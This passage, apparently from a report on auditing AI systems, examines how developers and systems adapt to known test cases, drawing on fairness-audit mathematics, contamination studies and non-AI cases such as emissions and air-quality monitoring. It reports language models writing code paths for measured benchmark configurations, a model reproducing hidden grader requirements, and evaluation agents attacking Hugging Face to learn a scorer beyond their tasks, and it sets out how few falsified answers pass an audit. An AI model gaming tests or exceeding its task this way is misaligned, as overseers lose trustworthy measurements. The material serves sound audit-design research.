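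Crash tests show what can happen when a developer works on the kind of case a tester has announced. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, rates how well cars protect people when a front corner hits an obstacle. At first it tested only the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, "good". Only one performed at the same level, and the others ranged from poor to acceptable, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

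The manufacturers hadn't cheated, and drivers were better protected in real crashes. The institute's research chief, David Zuby, told Just Auto that it had encouraged companies to begin with the tested side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* quotes a similar explanation from Toyota. The institute began testing the passenger's side in 2017, and FenderBender's *IIHS rates five small SUVs good* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating there in a new round in April 2018. In 2016, an audit using only driver-side results would have been right about how well these vehicles protected drivers but badly misleading about how well they protected everyone in the front seats.

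The choice of target population also determines whether a developer who trains on a regulator's published topics has improved the system generally or only trained it on material like the test. China's standard for generative AI lists 31 types of risk. If the regulator wants to know only about those 31, and the model does well on questions about them that are new to it and typical of what users ask, the developer has improved the system generally for the purposes of that audit. If the regulator wants to know about harmful answers of every kind, the developer has only trained the system on material like the test. Suppose, hypothetically, that the listed topics account for 60% of the harmful answers users receive, and that training halves the harmful answers on those topics and changes nothing else. The audit will then show a 50% fall in harmful answers, although the total that users receive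 will fall by only 30%.

### How few answers need to change

Altering answers can be very cheap. In the fairness audit described earlier, a developer could pass by changing two answers in 400. Godinot and colleagues prove more generally that a developer who would otherwise fail must change at least

$$m = \big\lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \big\rceil$$

answers, where $d$ is the true gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions on the audit set, $\varepsilon$ is the auditor's tolerance, $n_{\min}$ is the number of cases from the smaller group, and the brackets mean rounding up. One changed answer moves the rate of a group of $n$ cases by $1/n$, so the most effective changes are in the smaller group.

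Suppose a lender approves 120 of 200 applicants from group A (60%) and 108 of 200 from group B (54%), and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The gap is 6 points, which exceeds the tolerance by 1 point, or two of group B's 200 applicants. If the lender falsely tells the auditor that it approved two more people in group B, that group's reported rate rises to 55% and the lender passes. It has changed only two of its 400 answers, and no real applicant is better off.

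The number is so small partly because one percentage point is a small disparity. With 200 cases in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 4.9 points, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell a gap of 6 points from one of 5 even if no answers had been changed. But larger disparities can also be hidden by changing few answers. Hiding an excess of 10 points takes 20 changed answers, or 5% of the audit set, and only four if 40 of the 400 cases come from the smaller group.

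Godinot and colleagues also use their formula to estimate how many answers a developer would have to change to hide half of the gap between groups in models trained on real datasets. For COMPAS, a set of American criminal records used to predict reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 16.4 points, and the developer would have to change 39 of 1,389 answers. For HateDay, a collection of texts for testing hate-speech detectors, the gap between languages was only 0.8 points and the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases, so changing about seven of 18,225 answers would be enough.

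Such small changes are hard to catch by spot checks. If the lender's auditor later picked ten of the 400 answers at random and compared them with the decisions real applicants received, it would have about a 5% chance of finding either of the two false ones.

These figures assume that the developer recognises every audit query and can change any answer. The developer also benefits from having all the queries before answering any, because it can then work out its system's real answers and, if they would fail, send a similar set that passes, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes. If the auditor sends its queries one at a time, the developer must commit to its early answers before seeing the later queries, and the auditor can use each answer to choose the next query.

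Correcting the tested cases also makes the rule of three invalid. Under this rule, if 1,000 random cases all pass, the true failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the developer has corrected all 1,000 cases, the system is certain to pass them whether it fails in 0.1% of other cases or in half of them, so the 0.3% bound gives no information about its true failure rate.

A few remaining failures don't make the results trustworthy either. If the true rate is $p$ and the developer has corrected a share $c$ of the failures in the audit set, the auditor will observe a rate of about

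$$p\,(1-c).$$

An observed failure rate of 1% could mean that the true rate is 1% and the developer corrected nothing, or that the true rate is 10% and the developer corrected nine out of ten failures.

### What tested cases reveal about untested ones

A developer can correct only the tested cases because a system's behaviour on some cases needn't determine its behaviour on others. How much behaviour on the untested cases can vary, once behaviour on the tested cases is fixed, depends on the type of model. Yan and Zhang (2022) developed a way to measure this variation in *Active Fairness Auditing*.

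They assume that the company answers the auditor truthfully but may replace its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers on the tested cases, since the auditor could ask those again. An estimate is *manipulation-proof* if it remains correct, within a stated margin, for every model the company could switch to. In symbols, let $h^*$ be the company's model during the audit, $S$ the audit set and $\mathcal{H}(h^*, S)$ all the models of the same type that agree with $h^*$ on $S$. If $\mu(h)$ is the gap between groups under model $h$ and $\hat\mu$ the auditor's estimate, the requirement is

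$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}(h^*, S)} |\mu(h) - \hat\mu| \le \varepsilon.$$

A small version of one of their examples shows how demanding this is. A lender refuses everyone in group B, and the auditor knows that this won't change. Group A consists of ten equally common types of applicant, and the lender's model could approve any combination of them. The gap in approval rates between the groups is therefore the share of group A that the lender approves. The auditor tests five types and the lender refuses them all, so the gap appears to be zero. After the audit, the lender can start approving the other five types, which raises the gap to 50 percentage points without changing any of the tested answers.

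If the auditor tests eight types and the lender refuses them all, the gap can end up anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so an estimate of 10 is sure to be within 10 points of the truth. With 10,000 types instead of ten, the same guarantee would take 8,000 tests. But about 100 random tests are enough to estimate the current model's approval rate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, however many types there are. That estimate covers only the model the auditor tested, and random sampling doesn't restrict what the lender does next.

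Some models leave a developer much less room to change other decisions while keeping the tested ones the same. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above a single cutoff, somewhere between zero and $100,000. The auditor can ask about an income of $50,000, then $25,000 or $75,000 depending on the answer, and so on. After ten questions, the cutoff must lie within a range of about $100. The lender can still move the cutoff within that range, but its decisions about everyone outside the range are fixed if it keeps to a single cutoff and to its earlier answers. A linear model, which adds up weighted features of a case and compares the total with a cutoff, is similar. For well-behaved data, the number of questions needed to estimate it closely grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

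In general, the auditor can keep track of the set $V$ of models that fit all the answers so far. Yan and Zhang define the number of further questions it needs by

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gaps of the models in } V \text{ differ by at most } 2\varepsilon, \\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \mathrm{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $V[x,y]$ contains the models in $V$ that give answer $y$ to case $x$. The auditor picks the case whose less helpful answer would leave the least work to do. No strategy without randomness needs fewer questions in the worst case. Unfortunately, even approximating this cost is computationally infeasible in general, so Yan and Zhang also offer a more practical randomised method that comes within logarithmic factors of it.

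All of this depends on the model being too simple to give just any combination of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked what happens when it can. They proved that the difference between the largest and smallest gap the company could have after the audit is then

$$2 - (s_A + s_B),$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of groups A and B that the auditor tested. A gap can run from $-1$ (only group B gets a yes) to $+1$ (only group A does), so the largest possible difference is 2. If the auditor tests 10% of each group, 1.8 of it remains. The lender example fits the formula. The auditor tested half of group A and in effect knew all of group B, which leaves $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, or 50 percentage points.

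The formula depends on how many cases the auditor tests from each group, but not on which ones. So no strategy for choosing cases can beat a random sample with the same number from each group. Choosing each case based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the auditor learns nothing from those answers about the remaining cases.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs and that the model answers each with yes or no. It assumes that the auditor knows which group every input belongs to and measures the gap in favourable decisions between groups, though the argument extends to some similar measures of fairness. It also assumes that the company answers truthfully during the audit and sticks to those answers afterwards, so it doesn't cover a company that gives the auditor altered answers. Finally, it assumes that the model can produce any pattern of answers. An auditor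 who doesn't know what type of model the company uses has to assume this anyway.

The result means that, against a company with complete freedom to change its model, every method is equally weak unless the auditor tests a large part of all possible inputs. It is not a reason to prefer random sampling. The result is also about the worst case, where the company switches to the model with the largest possible gap between groups, and most companies have no reason to want that.

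A model that can't produce every possible set of answers can be nearly as hard to audit as one that can. Godinot and colleagues simulated a model that stores answers for 500 of 1,000 possible inputs and answers "no" to the rest. Even with the best choice of 300 inputs to test, the possible gaps still spanned about half of the full range.

Godinot and colleagues then trained four common types of model, from linear models to large collections of decision trees, on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and people's incomes. The more flexible the model, the more room it generally left for change after a random audit of 10% of the data. On the defendant and income data, the versions that predicted best were fairly inflexible, so a company that wanted only accurate predictions would tend to choose a model that is easy to audit. But a company that wanted more room for change could usually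 get it by giving up less than 1% of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues tested only small models for data in tables, though they expect their conclusion to hold for the large models that companies use now.

### Adaptation without intent

A developer can fit a system to known cases just by choosing among versions, without training on the cases or altering any answers. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which fails in 5% of real cases. It tests them all on the same 1,000 known cases and releases the one with the fewest failures. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the released version will fail on about 3.7% of the known cases on average, because the company picked the one that was luckiest on them. It will still fail in 5% of real cases.

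Selection can have a much larger effect when each version builds on the best one so far. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up programs for a graphics chip. The programs covered ten tasks from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. In each run, a model received a working program and proposed a revision. Test software checked that the revision gave correct results and measured its speed on about three configurations, such as particular problem sizes. A revision that scored higher replaced the current program. The model then saw detailed results and tried again, for 10 to 15 rounds. At the end, Gallego tested the final program on a configuration not used in the search.

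Nobody told the models to game the test, and the task descriptions specified that the programs should work on any configuration. Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 37 of these, the gain carried over to the new configuration, and in the other 16 (30%) it did not.

Gallego traced the cause of each of the 16 failures. Nine programs treated the measured configurations as special cases. In one cryptographic task, a parameter was 2 in every measured configuration, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast code path for that value alone. The program became eight times faster on the measured configurations but was slower than the original when the parameter was 3. Two programs gave wrong results on a code path the test had never run. Three used a method that suited the measured sizes or data but did poorly on others, and the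 remaining two had nothing wrong with them.

Those two are examples of what Gallego calls saturation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, made one program 40% faster overall, mainly on small problems. The new configuration was a very large problem, limited by the speed of the chip's memory, and the original program was already running it about as fast as the hardware allowed. The improvement was real, but it could not make the program much faster on this configuration. Judged only by the measured speeds, this looks like gaming, and telling the two apart requires examining the program and the hardware limit. Gallego therefore recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

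A program can also list known cases without gaming the test. In another task, the description named the three values a parameter could take, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate route for each and tuned all three equally well. Gallego counts this as a real improvement because the program does well wherever it is supposed to work. In this account, a program games the test when it lists cases and neglects those the test doesn't measure.

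Three task descriptions had revealed the final configuration by mistake, and some of the winning programs contained a route written specially for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the disclosure. Four programs had such a route with the disclosure, and none of the four did without it. In one case the disclosure had hidden a serious weakness. GPT-5.5's program was more than twice as fast as the original on the final configuration when the model had the disclosure, but about a third slower than the original when it didn't.

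It may be too strong to say that nothing like intent was involved, since GPT-5.5 justified one of its shortcuts by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known". A better example of selection alone is a multiplication program by Claude Opus 4.7. The model rewrote a shared piece of code, and the test rewarded the change because it doubled the program's speed in the mode being measured. In another mode, which the test didn't measure, the program used that code five times as often, overloaded the chip's fastest storage and ran at a third of its original speed. The program contained no special route for the test, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the other mode in ten rounds.

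Even very little feedback can let a system's score drift above its true performance. Gallego proves a limit on how large this excess can be when the only feedback in each round is whether the new version beat the old one. To keep the excess within a tenth of the scale over ten rounds, with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 530 randomly drawn configurations. The experiment used about three and gave much more detailed feedback.

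The 30% figure is uncertain. All the runs used one type of chip, with a single run for each combination of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of them, one produced the same result, another developed a different shortcut with almost the same weakness, and the third produced none of its earlier gain. An AI model also did the first classification of the causes. A second AI grader, which did not see the first one's answers, agreed with it on 15 of 21 programs, and on 18 of 21 when judging only whether the program had gamed the test.

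## How much results fall on fresh cases

The simplest way to measure adaptation is to write new cases to the old specification, test the system on both sets and compare. If the system passes a share $s_K$ of the known cases and a share $s_F$ of the fresh ones, the gap is

$$s_K - s_F.$$

A system that has improved generally should have a gap close to zero, but luck affects both scores. With 500 cases in each set and pass rates around 90%, luck alone can easily produce a three-point gap in either direction.

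### Separating exposure from difficulty

A bigger problem is that the new cases may be harder. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a set of programming tasks for AI agents, includes 731 public tasks and 276 private ones. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. It may have learned the public tasks in training, but the private tasks also come from start-ups' commercial code, which may be harder to work with than the open-source code behind the public ones. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the 26-point gap comes from prior exposure. The testers have set aside another 858 tasks that mirror the public ones, which should allow a fairer comparison.

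Building new cases by the same instructions doesn't guarantee equal difficulty either. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. The accuracy of image classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Yet the models kept nearly the same ranking, and gains on the old photographs came with larger gains on the new ones. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the fall, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

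Researchers can allow for difficulty by testing a reference system that had no chance to see either set, such as a model finished before the known cases were public. The estimated effect of adaptation is then

$$(s_K - s_F)_{\text{audited}} - (s_K - s_F)_{\text{reference}}.$$

Suppose a chatbot passes 96% of known cases and 88% of fresh ones, and the reference system passes 80% and 75%. The reference system's 5-point fall measures how much harder the fresh cases are, which leaves 3 of the chatbot's 8 points for adaptation. But the chatbot's failure rate tripled, from 4% to 12%, while the reference system's rose by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. Comparing failure rates this way suggests far more adaptation, so an auditor should decide in advance which comparison to use.

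The same reasoning applies when many systems take both tests. GSM1k (2024) was a private remake of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark designed in response to such leaks, several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private version. Some leading models of the time did almost as well on it as on the public one, which would be surprising if the new problems were much harder.

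### Familiar tasks in disguise

Another approach is to keep a task and disguise it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, links the retirement partly to leaked test material.

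Chen and colleagues renamed the projects' files, functions and variables, so that QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. They also reordered the code, rewrote the parts near the bug and reworded the description of the problem. They ran each project's own tests to check that the reordered and rewritten code still worked as before and still contained the bug.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from a harsher test, MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. One change requires file names to be in lower case. A memorised solution to the original task may therefore be wrong.

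| Model | What changed | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Appearance only | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | Appearance only | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Appearance only | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Appearance only | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | The task itself | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
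| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The task itself | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, so Gemini's larger fall isn't comparable with the others. For the three models tested on all 500 tasks, renaming caused most of the fall in scores. Rewording the description made no difference to two of them and lowered the third's score by 2 points.

The disguise might also have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after the model's release, with and without the disguise. It solved 19 (17.27%) both times. This is the right kind of control, but it is small. If the disguise had reduced success in the same proportion as on the old tasks, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference of four or five. The step counts are stronger evidence. With the disguise, the model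 took 76% more steps on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones. MaxxBench has no such control, so part of its larger falls may come from added difficulty.

It is less clear what the models had learned. When Chen and colleagues described the tasks piece by piece, each model reproduced details it hadn't been given in more than 65% of them, and specifics of the fix or its tests in more than 18%. But the projects are widely used. Familiarity with Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, makes a model more useful to people who work with Django, so the disguise may have removed some knowledge that helps real users.

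A model sometimes reveals its knowledge of a test by stating details that only the test's author should know. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, asks for a piece of music in four vocal parts without specifying their ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden grading tests check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports apparent cases of this during ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the model's predecessor. An AI judge counted these cases, and a better model may also be better at guessing what a grader will require. But an earlier investigation found that the model kept applying such rules after someone had edited the task to contradict them, which good guessing wouldn't explain.

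### Test questions in the training data

The same paper also searches for leaked questions in four base models, which are models not yet trained to act as assistants. A base model given some solved examples and one question from a public test tends to answer the question and then write more questions. If these questions and their answers match others in the test almost character for character, the model was very probably trained on them.

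Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and copied a spelling mistake from the set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as a wrong answer, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost less than 2 points each.

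That adjustment shows how much of a score comes from leaked questions, but not how the model would do on fresh ones, because it might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score was 3.66%, or six problems out of 164, because it had reproduced the other 158. It solved all six that it hadn't reproduced. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the questions it had reproduced and 86% of the rest. The benefit of the leak could therefore be much smaller than the adjusted scores suggest. It could also be larger than the six-point gap on GSM8K, because the model may have seen questions that it didn't reproduce.

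Researchers can measure the benefit more directly by training models with and without the test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) did this with MATH, a set of mathematics problems. With a single copy of the test in its training data, a model did better than the researchers projected it could with any amount of training on clean data. More training on fresh material reduced the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. The results still suggest that two developers who have both trained on an auditor's cases could gain very different amounts.

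### Small gaps and stable rankings

Some comparisons find almost no gap. *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of reasoning, compares 47 model configurations on public and private questions. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and the typical difference was well within the margin of error. The test was new, so developers had probably had little chance to train on its public questions. Such estimates also adjust for question difficulty, usually inferred from the models' own results, so a leak that helped every model equally would make the public questions look easy and leave no gap.

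*GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of general knowledge in Greek, reports correlations of about 0.99 between public and private scores. The rankings evidently changed little, but a correlation doesn't reflect a fall that affects every system equally. If every chatbot's score fell by seven points, the correlation would be perfect, but a chatbot that fell from 93% to 86% would no longer meet China's 90% requirement. Buyers choosing between models can often rely on a ranking, while a regulator with a pass threshold needs accurate scores. Rankings are also more likely to change when only some developers have trained on the test, as in ERNIE's case.

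*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 500 public and 500 private tasks in which models must use outside software tools. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The gaps averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source ones. They should be roughly equal across developers if the public tasks were just easier. The uneven gaps are suspicious, but the researchers decline to treat them as evidence of leaked answers, because they tested few models from each developer. The public tasks may also suit some developers' models better.

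In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and the results show how easily the effects of exposure can be confused with the effects of test choice. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On the centre's own nine benchmarks, two of them held out from developers, it was about eight months behind the best American models, according to CAISI (2026). Compared with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, it was 5 points behind on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on a held-out programming test, but it was also 14 points behind on a cybersecurity test that the centre doesn't describe as held out. DeepSeek may have trained on the tests it reported, or it may only have reported tests on which its model did well.

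### Training on the test distribution

Fresh cases from the test distribution are much less useful when the developer has trained on that distribution, because the system will do better on them too.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask any question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

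The researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training examples that came from the Arena: 0%, 30% or 70%. They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. An AI judge compared the answers with those of another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the 70% version won 49.9%. The Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. An auditor who used fresh questions from the Arena would have correctly found that the model had become much better at answering Arena users, but would have been wrong to assume that people elsewhere ask the same things. For example, in one released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

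Even when users write their own questions, some repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions they received through the Arena in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A developer who collects one month's questions therefore knows some of the next month's cases.

Providers could also test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead on the Arena's scale wins about 57% of contests instead of half.

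### Air quality on unmonitored days

The AI studies use benchmarks, where a bad score hurts a developer's reputation and sales. In some regulated fields, researchers have measured behaviour both on and outside tests that carry legal consequences.

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below set limits. Counties that exceed them face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites measure particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each year's dates in advance, so local governments and polluters know when the audit takes place.

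In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that measure pollution once every six days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic have no six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no gap at sites that measure every day, or around monitors for other pollutants that have no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored.

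The gap varied widely around this average. It was more than 7% in places where the previous month's level had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, but there was no gap where the air had recently been clean. A 7% gap is enough to change whether a county is found to meet the limit. If its air really contained 16 micrograms and the monitored days were 7% cleaner, the monitor would record just under 15.

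Public records show part of the mechanism. When local agencies expect bad air, they issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that agencies were 10% more likely to issue these warnings on monitored days, an increase that accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. People who breathed cleaner air on those days did benefit, but the county's record covered one day in six.

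Local agencies also run many of the monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that someone was switching them off strategically, and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers know more about their test than American counties know about theirs. They know the exact speeds the car will follow in the laboratory and how officials will calculate the result.

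After the EU adopted CO2 standards for cars in 2009, official emissions fell much faster than real ones. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024), the average official figure for combustion and hybrid cars fell 19.5% by 2022, from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre. The average on the road fell only 5.8%, from 172 to 162 grams, which is just over a third of the official reduction in grams.

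Road emissions would exceed laboratory emissions even without adaptation, because drivers use air conditioning, carry luggage and accelerate harder than the test requires. If these habits had stayed the same and explained the whole gap, road and laboratory emissions should have fallen in roughly the same proportion. Instead, road emissions went from 18% above the official laboratory figure to 37% above it. This points to savings that work mainly in the laboratory, and carmakers can find such savings without software like Volkswagen's, which detected emissions tests. The comparison is less clean than Zou's, because the road figures come from drivers who choose to log their fuel use online, and the 2022 laboratory figures had to be converted from a new test to the old one.

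The EU introduced that new test in 2017 to better reflect real driving. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry fuel meters, so the comparison no longer depends on volunteers. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that, for cars registered in 2021, road emissions exceeded official figures by 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. Those figures come from 617,194 cars, and the gap is about half what it was under the old test, according to CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier*. Carmakers know the new procedure as well as they knew the old one, so the gap seems to have narrowed because the test is more representative, not because it is more secret. The gap could widen again as carmakers learn what scores well on the new test.

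### School scores on a second test

In the 1990s Chicago began using a standardised test to decide which pupils had to repeat a year and which schools to put on probation. The economist Brian Jacob compared the results with those on a state exam that carried no such consequences. Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but younger pupils showed no comparable improvement on the state exam.

Teachers knew the test distribution because the test's format and the skills it covered changed little from year to year. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort on test day. A second test can reveal this kind of adaptation, which fresh questions in the old format would miss. But the second test must cover what the regulator cares about, because pupils who learned exactly what they were supposed to could still show no improvement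 on a test of different material.

### Predicting the effect in a legal audit

An auditor can't take a number from these studies and subtract it from a developer's score. Scores fell by 6 to 16 points on disguised or altered coding tasks, and some public and private scores hardly differed. All of these studies measured whether models could do something, and none measured harmful answers. If a chatbot failed 1% of an auditor's known safety cases, a 10-point fall would mean that it failed 11% of fresh ones. The coding studies don't show whether that is likely, because remembering how to fix a bug is different from declining to recommend a lethal dose.

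Legal penalties could push the effect in either direction. The air-quality results suggest that adaptation comes mostly from those close to failing, so an average over all developers would understate it for the developers whose verdict it could change. Answers are also much easier to alter than factory output. But a company that alters its answers to a regulator risks punishment if caught, while no law stops it from training on published topics. Severe penalties may therefore lead developers to train for the test instead of deceiving the auditor, and fresh cases from the same distribution would detect less of that training.

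The developer's knowledge is a better guide to where an auditor should look. If the developer may know the old cases, fresh ones are a good check. If it knows the test dates, the auditor needs measurements from other days, like the satellite data Zou used. If it knows the test distribution or the scoring rule, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as readings from the fuel meters in European cars.

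Measuring the gap in a particular audit takes many cases. Suppose a system fails 2% of known cases and 4% of equally difficult fresh ones. An auditor would need about 1,140 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. But an auditor with 1,140 fresh cases, drawn at random from the target population, can reach a verdict without measuring the gap. If the developer can't recognise them as test cases, the failure rate on those cases estimates how often the system fails for its users, whatever the developer did about the known cases.

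## Hidden test cases and how they leak

Test cases take a lot of work to write and grade, so auditors want to reuse good ones. In a hidden test, the auditor withholds the cases from the developer before and after use, so in principle they remain as useful as new ones. How long this lasts depends mainly on where the system runs and what the auditor reports to the developer.

### How NIST tests face recognition

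The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested face recognition software on hidden photographs since at least 2006. NIST knows who is in each photograph, and the software has to work out, for example, whether two photographs show the same person.

The developer sends NIST an encrypted copy of its compiled software, which NIST can run but can't easily read. Both sides first run the software on a few validation images. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that these images serve only to confirm that the software gives identical output in both places, and might not resemble the test photographs. NIST then runs the software on the hidden photographs, on its own computers. The software is not allowed to learn from the photographs or contact any server. If NIST detects an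 attempt to contact one, it stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.

NIST gives the developer error rates for whole datasets, groups of people and types of image, and publishes them under the developer's name. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the photographs stay at NIST, often even after an evaluation has ended. Developers still know a good deal about the test distribution. For instance, NIST tells them that it uses visa photographs and mugshots, and visa photographs roughly follow a published international standard.

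Developers also have secrets to protect. In its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST promises to treat the software as proprietary, to use it only for the agreed test and not to pass it on without permission.

NIST has since renamed the tests but kept the procedures. It allows one submission every four calendar months in the main face recognition tests, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated in April 2025). Its fingerprint test requires a wait of at least 120 days between submissions, under the *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025). Grother and colleagues write that the face recognition limit is meant to save computing time and to restrict "the rate at which developers can tune to the test data".

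These tests differ from a regulatory audit in two ways. NIST describes its test of age-estimation software as "not a certification program" and sets no minimum accuracy. Companies can also submit face recognition software that they don't sell, so a good result shows what a company can build, but its customers may get different software.

### Routes by which cases leak

Most commercial language models run only on the developer's computers. An auditor reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, so the developer receives every question. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, where a pupil can remember only a few questions, whereas a developer can log every question and train on it later. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that, for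 this reason, the testers of OpenAI's o3 model used only the "semi-private" questions of the reasoning test ARC-AGI and held back the fully hidden ones.

A developer can promise not to keep the test questions, but an auditor with only black-box access can't check whether it kept that promise. If the auditor sends the questions from ordinary user accounts, they are harder to pick out of the developer's logs, though the logs still contain them.

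Regulators also leak cases when they publish failures, which they may have to do to justify a fine. Suppose a chatbot fails 20 of 1,000 hidden cases and the auditor publishes all 20. If the developer corrects only those, the chatbot will pass all 1,000 cases in the next audit, while its failure rate in real use remains about 2%. Keeping the other 980 cases secret doesn't help the auditor detect this, because the chatbot already passed them.

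Some test cases leak before the auditor first uses them. If an auditor takes questions from websites or old exams, the developer may already have trained on them. The auditor could check by searching the web for each question, but a Google search gives the question to a company that develops AI models. Using a commercial model to grade the answers also gives the questions to that model's developer.

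The people who write, translate and grade the cases can also leak them, and some may work for developers too. If 50 people see a test set and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. An auditor can limit the damage by giving each person only part of the set. If scores later jump on one part and not on the others, the auditor can start by investigating the people who saw that part.

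Even the system under test may try to learn about the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answer keys. Agents joined in although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. An auditor therefore has to protect both the test cases and the scoring rule, including from the system being tested.

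### What repeated scores give away

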